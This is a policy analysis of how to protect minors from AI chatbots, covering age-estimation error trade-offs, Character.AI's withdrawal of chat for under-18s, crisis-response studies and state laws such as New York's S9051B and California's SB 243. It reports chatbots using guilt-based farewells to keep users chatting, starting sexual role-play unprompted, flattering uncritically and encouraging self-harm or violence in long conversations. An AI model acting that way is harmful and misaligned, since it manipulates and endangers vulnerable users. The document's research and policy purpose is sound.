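A company can accept fewer underage people by requiring a margin, called a buffer in the trial. If the software in this example accepts only people it judges to be at least 21, the 17-and-a-half-year-old's chance of passing drops from 42% to 8%, but the software also turns away 88% of those who have just turned 18. The approach proposed in the trial is to accept people who seem to be 21 or older, refuse those who seem to be under 15 and send everyone in between to a second check, such as a document. With an age limit of 18, most older teenagers and young adults would need that second check.

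Age-check errors usually do less harm when the user is close to the age limit. A 17-year-old who gets the adult version of ChatGPT a few months early will probably come to little harm, but a 12-year-old could be harmed. Companies should publish an error rate for each year of age, because a single rate for all minors hides this difference.

### What moving the threshold does

A system that predicts age from behaviour usually produces a score, and the company chooses how high the score must be before it treats someone as a minor. In an invented example, a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100,000 are minors. At a middle cutoff, the system catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

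| Setting | Minors restricted | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Adults as a share of everyone restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: catches 75%, wrongly flags 1% | 75,000 | 25,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
| Middle: catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 90,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| Stricter: catches 97%, wrongly flags 15% | 97,000 | 3,000 | 135,000 | 58% |

At the middle setting, a third of restricted users are adults, even though the system correctly classifies 95% of adults. Adults outnumber minors nine to one, so even a small error rate restricts many of them. On a product where only 2% of users were minors, the same system would restrict 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so nearly three in four restricted users would be adults.

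Each step towards strictness also restricts more adults for each additional minor caught. Going from the looser setting to the middle one catches 15,000 more minors and restricts 36,000 more adults, or 2.4 adults for each minor. The next step catches 7,000 more minors and restricts 90,000 more adults, or about 13 adults for each minor.

Appeals reduce the number of adults wrongly restricted, but they can also give minors access to the adult version again. If two-thirds of the 45,000 adults verify their age, 15,000 remain restricted. If 10,000 of the restricted minors send a selfie and the software mistakes 5% of them for adults, 500 regain the adult version. The system would not catch them again, because OpenAI does not predict the age of verified users.

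### What happened when pornography sites began to check

Nobody has measured where chatbot users go after an age check. The closest evidence comes from pornography sites, after American states began requiring them to check visitors' ages in 2023. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, David Lang and colleagues (2025) studied these laws using synthetic control. They compared each state that had a law with a weighted mix of states that didn't, choosing the weights so that the mix matched the state's Google searches before the law. They attributed any later difference in searches to the law.

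About three months later, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for the largest site that didn't comply had risen by 48% and searches for VPNs by 24%. The first increase looks like people switching sites, and the second looks like people preparing to get around the checks. Because the percentages have different starting points, they don't show that nearly everyone who left one site went to the other. Searches also don't measure visits, and Google's data don't show searchers' ages.

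Britain has required age checks since July 2025, and Barnes and colleagues cite a 30% to 50% fall in visits. The real fall was probably smaller, because VPNs hid some visitors. The surge in VPN subscriptions may overstate the lasting rise in VPN use. Ofcom, the British regulator, found that daily use more than doubled after the checks began but later fell part of the way back.

Neither set of figures separates adults who avoid a check from minors who evade it. An adult who doesn't want to show a passport to a pornography site may use a VPN or go elsewhere. A 14-year-old who does the same defeats the purpose of the law, which was meant to keep out only minors. Adults probably account for most of the change in Britain. If one visitor in ten had been a minor, a share assumed here for illustration, removing every minor would have cut visits by only about 10%, so a fall of 30% or more would have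 to come mainly from adults.

It would therefore be wrong for supporters to count the whole fall as children protected, or for opponents to count every new VPN customer as a child who got past the checks. To find out how the checks affected minors, researchers would have to ask minors which sites they used and how they reached them, both before and after the checks began.

Requiring documents could produce the same pattern with chatbots, because switching to a chatbot that doesn't require them is as easy as switching to another pornography site. OpenAI's approach gives people less reason to leave. The 14-year-old keeps her algebra help without showing documents, and she may not care that she has lost romantic role-play. A teenager who came for the role-play still has as much reason to leave.

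### Privacy and people without documents

When OpenAI first announced that it might ask some users for identification, it conceded that this was "a privacy compromise for adults" but thought it worth making, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, so a link between a conversation and a passport would be more sensitive than most.

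Defenders of age checks reply that a check need not keep any data. This is at least technically possible for facial checks. Most of the facial systems in the Australian trial kept no images, and two providers could estimate age on the user's device, so the picture never had to leave it. A checker can also limit what it tells the chatbot company to whether a user is over 18. OpenAI's arrangement provides some of this protection, because OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but never the selfie or document, which Persona deletes within seven days.

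Data kept for seven days can still be stolen, and users can't easily confirm that a company has deleted it. In October 2025 Discord, a chat platform, said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age. Biometric Update reports that the Australian trial found some providers building tools that would let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age. An auditor could check whether a company deletes data as promised, but a law that also required proof of every age check would push companies to keep more data.

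Predicting age from behaviour avoids the selfie but still raises a privacy problem, because OpenAI infers each user's age from conversations they had for other reasons. Where verification is available, users can avoid this by showing Persona their face or documents.

Requiring identity documents also excludes adults who don't have them. Persona accepts only a valid government document with a name, birth date and photo, so an adult with an expired licence has to rely on the selfie. The selfie should work for a 50-year-old, but it is least reliable for someone who has just turned 18, and young adults may be less likely than older ones to have a driving licence. In Italy, where Persona may ask for both a selfie and a document, an adult without a document may have no way to appeal.

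Facial age estimation is less accurate for some groups than for others. Some systems in the Australian trial were less accurate for older adults, for people who weren't white and for women and girls near the age limits. Companies had trained their software on few pictures of Indigenous Australians. Hanaoka and colleagues also found that accuracy depended on sex, region of birth and image quality, and that no algorithm was best for everyone. A company that uses facial estimation should therefore offer another way to prove age and check which users need it.

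### What an error costs

How many errors are acceptable depends on what happens to the people the system gets wrong:

| Who the system judges | If minors lose the product | If minors get a safer version |
|---|---|---|
| An adult it takes for a minor | Loses everything until she proves her age | Loses some subjects and kinds of role-play |
| A minor it recognises | Loses the homework help too, and may look for another chatbot | Keeps the homework help, with more safeguards |
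| A minor it misses | Gets the adult version | Gets the adult version |

In the invented example, the strictest setting restricted about 13 more adults for each extra minor it caught. That is worthwhile only if missing a minor does at least 13 times as much harm as restricting an adult. Many people would accept that if the adult loses only violent role-play for the few minutes it takes to send a selfie. Few would accept it if a freelance translator loses her main work tool because her passport has expired. A company can therefore justify a stricter threshold if it gives users flagged as minors a safer version instead of shutting them out. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s, so it has less room to restrict adults by mistake.

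An age check that moves minors to a teen version helps only as much as that version is safer than the adult one. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts through ChatGPT before and after the teen version began, and found that some protections had become worse, though the refusal of explicit sexual role-play held up. Even if OpenAI identified every minor, it would have to improve the replies they get in a crisis.

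## Cutting minors off from companion chatbots

Character.AI went further than OpenAI by announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. This is the closest real case to a prohibition of AI for minors, although they could still use any other companion chatbot that allowed minors.

### How Character.AI withdrew its chat

A growing number of families had sued Character.AI over the previous year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). In the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, a death that the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) dates to February 2024. Her lawsuit alleged that the product's design encouraged emotional dependence and gave vulnerable users too little protection. The case has since settled, so it won't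 establish whether the chatbot contributed to his death. In its announcement of the ban, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots*, the company said that it had not made the decision lightly but thought it was right, given the questions people had raised about teenagers and the technology.

Character.AI cut minors off gradually, first limiting them to two hours of chat a day and then lowering the limit, according to Fortune (2025). Estimates of average use on the site range from 75 minutes to two hours a day, so the first limit probably affected mainly heavy users. Sherwood News reports that some of the most active teenagers also got a few extra weeks of hour-long chats.

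The company replaced chat for minors with ways to make videos, stories and streams with the same characters, which the Australian regulator, eSafety, describes as non-chat features. Teenagers can still put a favourite character into a story, but they can't have a conversation with it about their day.

### What teenagers had been doing there

The new format could replace only some of what teenagers did on Character.AI. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* draws on posts from the company's official Discord server between December 2024 and March 2025, well before the ban. Of the 4,172 users who introduced themselves there, half said they were 13 to 17 and a third gave no age, so minors made up about three-quarters of those who gave one. The researchers also examined 148 posts in which minors discussed the characters and how they used them.

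Much of this use was play. Teenagers wrote role-plays with casts of characters, borrowed heroes from games and anime, and insulted the bots to see how they would reply. Of the users under 18, 59% had created at least one character, and one teenager had developed a plot that filled three books. Teenagers tended to switch characters as their favourite shows changed, instead of staying with a single companion.

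Other uses were more personal. Some teenagers had "comfort bots" for a break-up, a period or exam nerves. One said a character had told them to talk to a friend at school. A 14-year-old preferred characters who played family members, "because I have family issues".

Some of the posts support the company's decision. Young users complained that characters kept making romantic or sexual advances, even when the user was playing a child or a sibling. But they were asking Character.AI to fix the characters, and a ban on chat stops the advances only by ending every other conversation too. Members of an official server are also likely to be more enthusiastic than most users.

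Suppose the 14-year-old had been using Character.AI to write a vampire story and to complain to one of the vampires about a friend who had stopped speaking to her. After November 2025, she could have continued the story in some form, but she would have had to complain about her friend somewhere else.

### Where the users went

Small developers hoped to attract young people who had been cut off from companion chatbots. Reddit threads filled with teenagers pleading for alternatives, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). Dennis Colley, who launched a companion site called HereHaven in January 2026, said he was "totally trying to capitalise" on people leaving Character.AI. He said his core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old. Noé Campo, who built Seewa AI in three weeks, keeps a list of more than 40 Reddit pages where he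 can promote it.

Many of the sites the Bureau reviewed only asked users to tick a box to confirm their age. Some offered characters built around coercion or self-harm. Campo could read every conversation on Seewa AI, although the site told users that their chats were encrypted and private. Minh Luong, who built the platform OpenCharacter, had read many of his users' chats. He said that most were romantic or sexual role-play and that the users seemed young, but he collected no data on their ages. He let users connect AI models whose safeguards had been removed.

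So some minors did move to other products, at least some of them to worse ones. How many moved is unknown. Similarweb, which tracks web traffic, doesn't separate out users under 18, and nobody seems to have published a survey showing what share moved. The developers' own figures are little help. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users and OpenCharacter about 100,000, compared with more than 20 million a month on Character.AI before the ban. Other teenagers may have gone to the larger uncensored sites, switched to ChatGPT, lied about their age or stopped using chatbots.

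Growth at a rival site wouldn't show how many minors moved there either, because adults also had reasons to leave Character.AI. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes a revolt among its users over advertisements, usage limits and guardrails. Without knowing what share of minors moved to other sites, nobody can complete the harm comparison for the one large ban a company has tried.

### Distress when a companion disappears

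Losing a companion chatbot may itself cause some of the harm from a ban. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 cases since 2023 in which a company shut down, restricted or changed a chatbot that people used for companionship. In 20 of them the company did not adequately explain the change beforehand, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to save conversations.

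The researchers then modelled 19 of the cases, using about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from forums devoted to the products. Software checked each one for signs of anxiety, loneliness and other distress. The model used each forum's previous 90 days and three comparison forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, to predict what would have happened without the disruption. The researchers treated any difference between the prediction and the next 14 days of actual activity as the effect of the disruption.

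The table gives the immediate changes in the odds that a post expressed each kind of distress. The last two columns compare disruptions with and without the named feature.

| Distress expressed | After an average disruption | Extra rise if the change cut off part of the relationship | Extra rise if the company gave no practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 11.5% | 45.6% | No clear difference |
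| Anxiety | 10.1% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Stress | 5.8% | 12.3% | No clear difference |
| Loneliness | No clear change | 35.2% | 49.2% |
| Depression | No clear change | 9.7% | 7.7% |

The average changes are small. If 2 in every 100 posts had expressed suicidal thoughts beforehand, a rise of 11.5% in the odds would make it about 2.2. The estimates are also imprecise, with a range for suicidal thoughts from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 25%. At the rate the researchers estimated, the extra loneliness where a company gave no help would disappear in about ten days, but they found no clear decline in suicidal expression over the two weeks.

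Poor communication made no clear difference at first, but depression then rose by 1.4% a day relative to cases where the company had explained the change. Disruptions aimed at children or other vulnerable groups did not have clearly worse effects. This is weak evidence that children cope as well as adults, because only nine of the 30 cases involved such groups and the model may have included fewer than nine.

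The under-18 ban is among the 30 cases, but Do and colleagues don't list the 19 they modelled, so it may not have contributed to these figures. Even if it did, the figures describe forums where adults and teenagers post together. Distress in a forum's posts can rise because its unhappiest members post more often, without any individual getting worse. The software could also misclassify angry talk of a company "killing" a character as something more serious. Unless users had lost access altogether, the researchers included a case only if there was a record of users reacting badly, which probably makes disruptions look more harmful than they usually are.

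A second study, *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), helps explain why people react so differently. It draws on about 800 posts from five Reddit forums about how relationships with chatbots end. Users who gave the chatbot a name and called it "he" or "she" tended to describe heartbreak, while those who treated it as a service complained of inconvenience. People who accepted that the companion was gone were more likely to move on than those who thought they could get it back, who often got stuck in repeated attempts to restore it.

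Users who chose to end the relationship seemed to get more closure, although they may already have been less attached. Several users called Character.AI's ban on minors "absolute hell", but Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider it a much-needed step. They object to how companies end these relationships, and they found no major platform that had deliberately designed an ending.

### How to withdraw access

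Together, the two studies suggest four steps for a company that closes a companion chatbot to minors, though neither study tested the steps as a package:

1. **Give notice, with a date that won't move.** Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they were warned before an AI conversation ended, especially if they were strongly attached. The company should also make clear that the chat isn't coming back, so that users don't spend months trying to restore it. Character.AI gave about four weeks' notice. Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023, gave about one.
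2. **Reduce the hours in stages.** A falling limit gives a heavy user time to find something else to do in the evening. Neither study compares this with a clean break, however, and the extra weeks that Character.AI gave its most active teenagers may have helped them or merely prolonged the loss.
3. **Let users keep what they wrote.** Inflection, the maker of a chatbot called Pi, gave users tools to export their conversations. This matters for teenagers who have written whole stories. But an archive can also keep someone stuck. One user repeatedly loaded old conversations into a new chatbot to revive a companion, and called it an addiction. Exporting a readable document is probably the best compromise, although a teenager could still paste it into another chatbot.
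4. **Arrange human support before the cut-off.** While the chat still works, the company can show every young user how to reach a counsellor or crisis service. It can also tell parents the date, since distress seems to be greatest in the first days. The finding on practical help supports this step only indirectly, because the researchers counted refunds and exported data as help along with mental health support.

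Character.AI should also follow up with the teenagers it cuts off, after one month and again after six, to ask what they are using. It could survey those who still log in to make stories, but it would miss those who left altogether.

### The case for a legal ban

The best argument for a law is that Character.AI's decision doesn't bind its competitors. Meetali Jain, whose organisation represented Garcia, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the scramble for Character.AI's former users was "a race to the bottom". If every company had to exclude minors, fewer of those turned away would move to a laxer rival.

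The federal GUARD Act would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors and require chatbots to tell users of all ages that they are not human and have no professional credentials. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots had sexually explicit exchanges with minors or urged them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office. More than 400 parents wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee in support. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a committee member, argued in remarks published by his office that social media had shown that lawmakers can't rely on companies to regulate themselves.

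Common Sense Media argues for closing companions to minors partly because of the products' failures in its own tests. Companions also handle simulated crises worse than assistants do. Supporters can add that these companies make money from users' attachment. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School analysed 1,200 farewells on the six most-downloaded companion apps and found emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt, in 37.4% of the chatbots' replies. In a follow-up study, such tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. They may make a lonely 13-year-old feel that she is hurting someone by going to bed, even if an adult may find them merely irritating.

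A law would be hard to enforce against the smallest sites. Campo runs Seewa AI alone from Paris and was making about $100 a month when the Bureau interviewed him, so an American regulator would gain little by suing him. Cristina López G, a former analyst of harmful chatbots, told the Bureau that legislation can't remove demand, and that some users teach one another to build chatbots without safeguards. Control through app stores may work better. SpicyChat, a companion service, lost its iPhone app because of store policies, although users could still reach the service on the web.

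### The case against, and where the bills stand

The main difficulty is defining a companion. A similar concern led California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto AB 1064 in October 2025. The bill would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom supported the aim but said that such broad restrictions could lead to a total ban on minors' use of conversational AI, and that teenagers need to learn to use it safely.

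The GUARD Act's first draft had the same problem. Lawmakers have since narrowed the bill to systems designed to simulate emotional or interpersonal interaction, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The narrower bill would probably not cover the 14-year-old's use of ChatGPT, but a definition broad enough to cover her personal conversations there would raise Newsom's objection again.

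EFF still opposes the narrower bill because of its effects on privacy, online speech and parents' freedom to choose. Adults would have to prove their age to use a companion. A parent who thought a role-play app was good for a shy 16-year-old's writing could not permit it. Ambrose argues that blanket bans copy ineffective social media rules, and warns that the nearly 100 state chatbot bills introduced could produce a confusing patchwork.

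The privacy objection is serious, but it applies less to companions than to assistants, because fewer people need a companion for work or study. The objection about parents' choice is harder to answer for role-play and creative writing than for simulated romance. Britain's plan covers only romantic companions, so it would restrict creative writing less.

| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
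|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act, United States | Bans AI companions for minors | Passed committee unanimously on 30 April; apparently no vote yet in the full Senate |
| AB 1064, California | Would have barred companions that could foreseeably cause certain harms to children | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| Kim–Husted bill, United States | Limits companions' behaviour and requires parental safeguards | Introduced in the Senate in July |
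| New York's chatbot law | Bans a dozen unsafe features for under-18s | Signed in October; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| British plan | Sets a minimum age of 18 for romantic companions | Announced in June |

Congress is divided over how far to go. The House passed a package on children's online safety in June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four competing proposals in August, some on chatbots, and that several senators have called the House package "toothless". The Kim–Husted bill would prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romance with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

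States have moved faster, mostly by regulating the product instead of banning it. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes New York's law and one from California. The California law, which Newsom signed in September 2026, requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

The research on grief supports phasing in a ban much more strongly than it supports rejecting one, because it covers people who already had a companion chatbot. A 12-year-old who never starts using one would have no companion to grieve. A law could bar new under-age users immediately and set a later cutoff for existing ones, with gradually reduced hours and help until then. The drawback is that the teenagers who are already most attached, and perhaps most at risk, would keep their access the longest.

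## Limiting what chatbots may do with minors

A ban on companion chatbots would not affect the product that many teenagers treat as a companion. JCOTS cites a 2025 British survey in which ChatGPT was the favourite "companion" among users aged 13 to 17, at 78%. Feature restriction can cover ChatGPT because it applies harm reduction to the chatbot's design. The 14-year-old could still ask ChatGPT about algebra and complain about her friend, but it wouldn't flirt with her or tell her it had missed her.

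Some companies already set such limits voluntarily. According to JCOTS, Google's safeguards for minors stop Gemini from simulating intimacy, expressing personal needs or acting as a companion, and Gemini periodically reminds users under 18 that it isn't human.

### What each measure targets

| Measure | Harm it targets | Has anyone measured the effect on users? |
|---|---|---|
| No romantic or sexual role-play | Sexual content, attachment | Apparently not |
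| No claims to be human or to have feelings | Attachment, misplaced trust | Apparently not |
| Limits on memory of emotional details | Attachment, loss of privacy | Apparently not |
| Less flattery | False beliefs, withdrawal from other people | One experiment, on satisfaction with social life |
| No pressure to stay | Overuse | Only on how long people keep chatting |
| Break reminders | Overuse, lost sleep | Apparently not |
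| Crisis detection and referral to people | A bad reply to a child in crisis | Apparently not; tests assess only the replies |

A block on sexual role-play is the easiest measure to check, because a tester can ask the chatbot to engage in it. ChatGPT's teen version passed that test. But a chatbot may also start sexual role-play itself. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* analyses 17,053 quotations from Reddit posts that software had classed as probably written by teenagers. A recurring complaint was that role-play turned romantic or sexual against the user's wishes. A company therefore has to test what its chatbot does in an innocent story as well as what it refuses.

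Telling children "this is not a person" may not prevent attachment. In the same posts, users who knew that their companion was artificial still described guilt, obligation and grief. Stopping a chatbot from writing "I'll be lonely without you" may do more than a label because it removes the reason for the guilt, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

Memory makes separate conversations feel like a shared history. If ChatGPT forgot the quarrel with her friend overnight, the 14-year-old would have less of a relationship to become attached to, and the company would hold less information about her. But she would also have to explain the quarrel again every time she brought it up. The researchers who studied the posts want users to control what a chatbot remembers. That seems right for a 17-year-old, but a 13-year-old who is already attached would probably choose to keep everything.

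The best-documented pressure to stay comes when a user tries to leave. De Freitas found that manipulative replies kept people chatting after they said goodbye. JCOTS also lists subtler methods, such as ending a reply with a teaser or another question. Banning all follow-up questions would be a mistake, since a tutor that asks "What would you try next?" is teaching. But requiring chatbots to accept a goodbye would deprive users of almost nothing.

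The experiment on flattery is the best evidence for any of these measures. JCOTS reports that researchers assigned a representative sample of 3,000 people to different chatbots. Those whose chatbot affirmed them uncritically later found that dealing with people took more effort, and were less satisfied with their real social lives. The result supports limits on flattery, though it doesn't show that anyone came to harm.

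Break reminders look like the weakest of these limits. Several states require one every three hours, but even on Character.AI, average use before the ban was at most about two hours a day, so a typical user would never have seen one. A teenager who spreads three hours of chatting across the day might not see one either, and anyone who does can dismiss it.

### How chatbots respond to a simulated crisis

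JCOTS summarises a 2025 study in which researchers simulated adolescents in crisis and recorded how 10 assistants and 15 companion chatbots replied. The scenarios included suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use.

| | Assistants | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an appropriate response | More than 80% | 22.2% |
| Recognised the need for professional help | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Referred the user to a specific service | 73.3% | 11.1% |
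| Had an explicit policy on self-harm content | 100% | 46.7% |

The percentages fit three conversations with each chatbot, or 30 for the assistants and 45 for the companions. If so, assistants gave a specific referral in 22 conversations and companions in 5. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, though three conversations are too few to judge any single product. The assistants recognised the need for help in 27 conversations, so in at least five they recognised it but didn't say whom to contact, which should be easy to fix.

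Chatbots' failure to make crisis referrals may not have been fixed. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's 2026 test, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the referrals it should have made, about the same share as the assistants tested in 2025. The two tests used different prompts and scoring, so they don't rule out some improvement. But models became far better at mathematics and programming in that time, and a similar improvement in crisis referrals would probably have been visible.

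The institute's comparison of ChatGPT before and after its teen version launched found that some protections got worse. This is the closest thing to a trial of a teen mode, but no teenagers took part. A proper trial would give the new safeguards to some teenagers months before others and compare the two groups' sleep, mood and contact with friends. A company that introduces a feature in stages could do this at little extra cost.

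Short tests also miss what happens in long conversations. JCOTS describes a 2026 analysis of more than 390,000 messages from real conversations between chatbots and 19 people who said that extended use had seriously harmed them. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. When users expressed thoughts of violence against others, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. The analysis included only people who reported harm, so the rates for ordinary users are surely much lower. But other research also suggests that safeguards can fail as a conversation grows longer, so companies should test how their chatbots handle a crisis late in a long conversation as well as at the start.

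Better replies seem possible. JCOTS cites another 2026 study in which models trained specifically for mental health support handled crises significantly better than general-purpose ones. An assistant that detects a crisis could pass the conversation to such a model.

Lawmakers also have to decide what happens when software detects a possible crisis. The chatbot can show a crisis line's number, the company can alert a parent, or it can call emergency services, which a Virginia bill would have required it to attempt within 24 hours. False alarms do more harm at each step. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations involves a real crisis, and that the software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 900 real crises and about 10,000 false ones. Showing a phone number to 10,000 people who don't need it does little harm, but sending police to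 their homes would do a lot.

### What New York's law requires

New York has gone further than any other state in writing such measures into law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its bill on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so companies have about nine weeks to prepare. The Assembly had passed it unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government. Common Sense Media and the state's attorney general helped write it.

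The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system with a written or spoken interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It calls these systems "covered AI companions", but the definition plainly includes ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It exempts customer-service bots, systems that a business uses internally, and tools for efficiency, research or technical assistance that can't respond on other topics.

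The law then lists 12 "unsafe" features. The last row of this table is a power to add more:

| Aim | What the chatbot may not do with a minor |
|---|---|
| No pretence of being a person | Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions; mislead minors about being a machine |
| No simulated relationship | Imply a personal or professional relationship or a position of authority; offer personal opinions or emotional appeals; flatter; raise the user's emotions beyond a direct response to what she wrote |
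| Little memory | Use health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago |
| No dangerous or sexual content | Endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct |
| No isolation or overuse | Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help; put engagement above its own safety guardrails |
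| Later additions | Anything else that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general bans it by regulation |

A company may offer these features only to users it has found to be adults through an approved method of age assurance. Until then, every user in New York, including adults, gets the restricted version. The company can accept a user's word that she is a minor, but not that she is an adult. It must offer more than one way of checking age, at least one of which doesn't rely on a government document or lets the user stay anonymous to the company. It must delete the information collected for the check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

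This arrangement avoids a weakness of most age limits. The 14-year-old still gets the restricted version if she opens an account with a false birth date or uses a chatbot without an account, and a company can't escape its duties by failing to ask users' ages.

The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, repayment of profits and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The text doesn't give families their own right to sue.

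### Is it a ban on ordinary assistants?

New York's law does not ban minors from using AI assistants, but the announcement that the bill had passed its first committee was headed *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. Opponents also considered it a ban. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier draft, that the bill would cover homework tutors, reading and language-learning apps, and tools for people with disabilities. Sepe (2026), writing for the technology industry in *Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, argued that vague definitions would discourage useful AI for young people and wanted the rules to apply up to age 13 instead of 18.

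How close the law comes to a ban depends on what the 14-year-old wants to do. An assistant can explain algebra without breaking the law. It might have to stop telling her that her question is great, and "I think you dropped a minus sign" could count as a personal opinion. Calling itself her tutor may imply a professional relationship. A company can remove these phrases without hurting her progress in algebra.

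Her questions about her friend are harder to answer under the law. The assistant could still suggest ways to start a conversation with the friend, but it couldn't say who it thought was in the wrong, and the next day it couldn't use what she had told it. The memory rule might make some replies less safe. If she wrote on Monday that she had been thinking about suicide, the law appears to stop the assistant from using that on Tuesday to answer an ambiguous message more carefully. The attorney general can make rules to carry out the law, and it would be good to address this problem first.

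The penalty matters as much as the list. The law applies to outputs "at any point" in an interaction, and no company can guarantee every sentence a language model writes. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies a day to minors in New York, and one in 10,000 contains a forbidden phrase. If each counted as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million a day. A court would be very unlikely to impose that for stray compliments, but a cautious company could decide that serving minors isn't worth the risk. To exclude them, it would have to check everyone's age, because the same rules protect users whose age is unknown.

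So the law prohibits assistants as companies now design them but leaves room for a plainer kind. Whether minors get that plainer version or nothing depends on how the attorney general interprets the wording. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit focused on data protection, told Levy that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Hochul described the law more narrowly at the signing, saying that minors would no longer have access to chatbots that pretend to be "their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends" (quoted by LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

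### California's law and the common pattern

California took a lighter approach a year earlier, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which became the model for other states.

| | California's SB 243 | New York's S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Nearly all conversational AI |
| Who gets the protections for minors | Users whom the company knows to be minors | Everyone, until the company finds that a user is an adult |
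| Sexual content | Reasonable measures against explicit images and against telling a minor to have sex | No output that is, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct |
| Breaks | A reminder at least every three hours | No requirement |
| Crisis | A published protocol, with referral to a crisis service | No promotion or facilitation of self-harm |
| Who can act | Anyone injured by a violation, for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general, for up to $25,000 per violation |

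SB 243 has large gaps. It doesn't clearly bar written sexual role-play with a minor, as long as the chatbot produces no explicit images and doesn't directly tell the minor to have sex. It's also unclear which assistants the law covers. CalMatters (2025) read it as covering ChatGPT, which can sustain a relationship, but JCOTS reports concern that the exemptions could exclude mainstream companies. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support after the industry obtained some of those exemptions.

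SB 243 is better designed than New York's S9051B in one respect. It requires chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, whereas S9051B mostly lists things a chatbot mustn't say. A chatbot could comply with S9051B's list by refusing to discuss suicide at all. An older New York law on AI companions partly covers this gap. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead*, that law requires companies to route users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to AI, but it defines companions more narrowly.

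By the end of July 2026, JCOTS counted 16 states with chatbot laws, although elsewhere it gives 16 as the number of laws. LaCasse reports 12 states, probably because people disagree about what counts as a chatbot law. Connecticut, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Oregon and Washington are among the states that modelled proposals on SB 243. Most proposals share these provisions:

- regular notices that the chatbot isn't human
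- a protocol for detecting a crisis and referring the user to help
- a ban on posing as a licensed medical professional
- annual reports on safety and harmful incidents
- stricter rules for minors on sexual content, manipulative design and unpredictable rewards
- exemptions for customer service, business tools, smart speakers and video games
- enforcement by the attorney general

Notices and protocols are common because companies can adopt them without changing much. They are also among the measures with the least evidence.

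California has since added a stricter law, SB 1119, which legislators named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose family blames ChatGPT. The law sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Like a school tutor's alerts, these risk raising false alarms and leading children to confide elsewhere.

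OpenAI supported SB 1119. The lawyer Kandi Parsons explains in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law* (2026) that companies that pay for safety controls generally want their competitors to face the same requirements. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reports that the law's independent audits stay confidential, so parents and researchers can't use them to find out which products are safer.

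### Objections and replies

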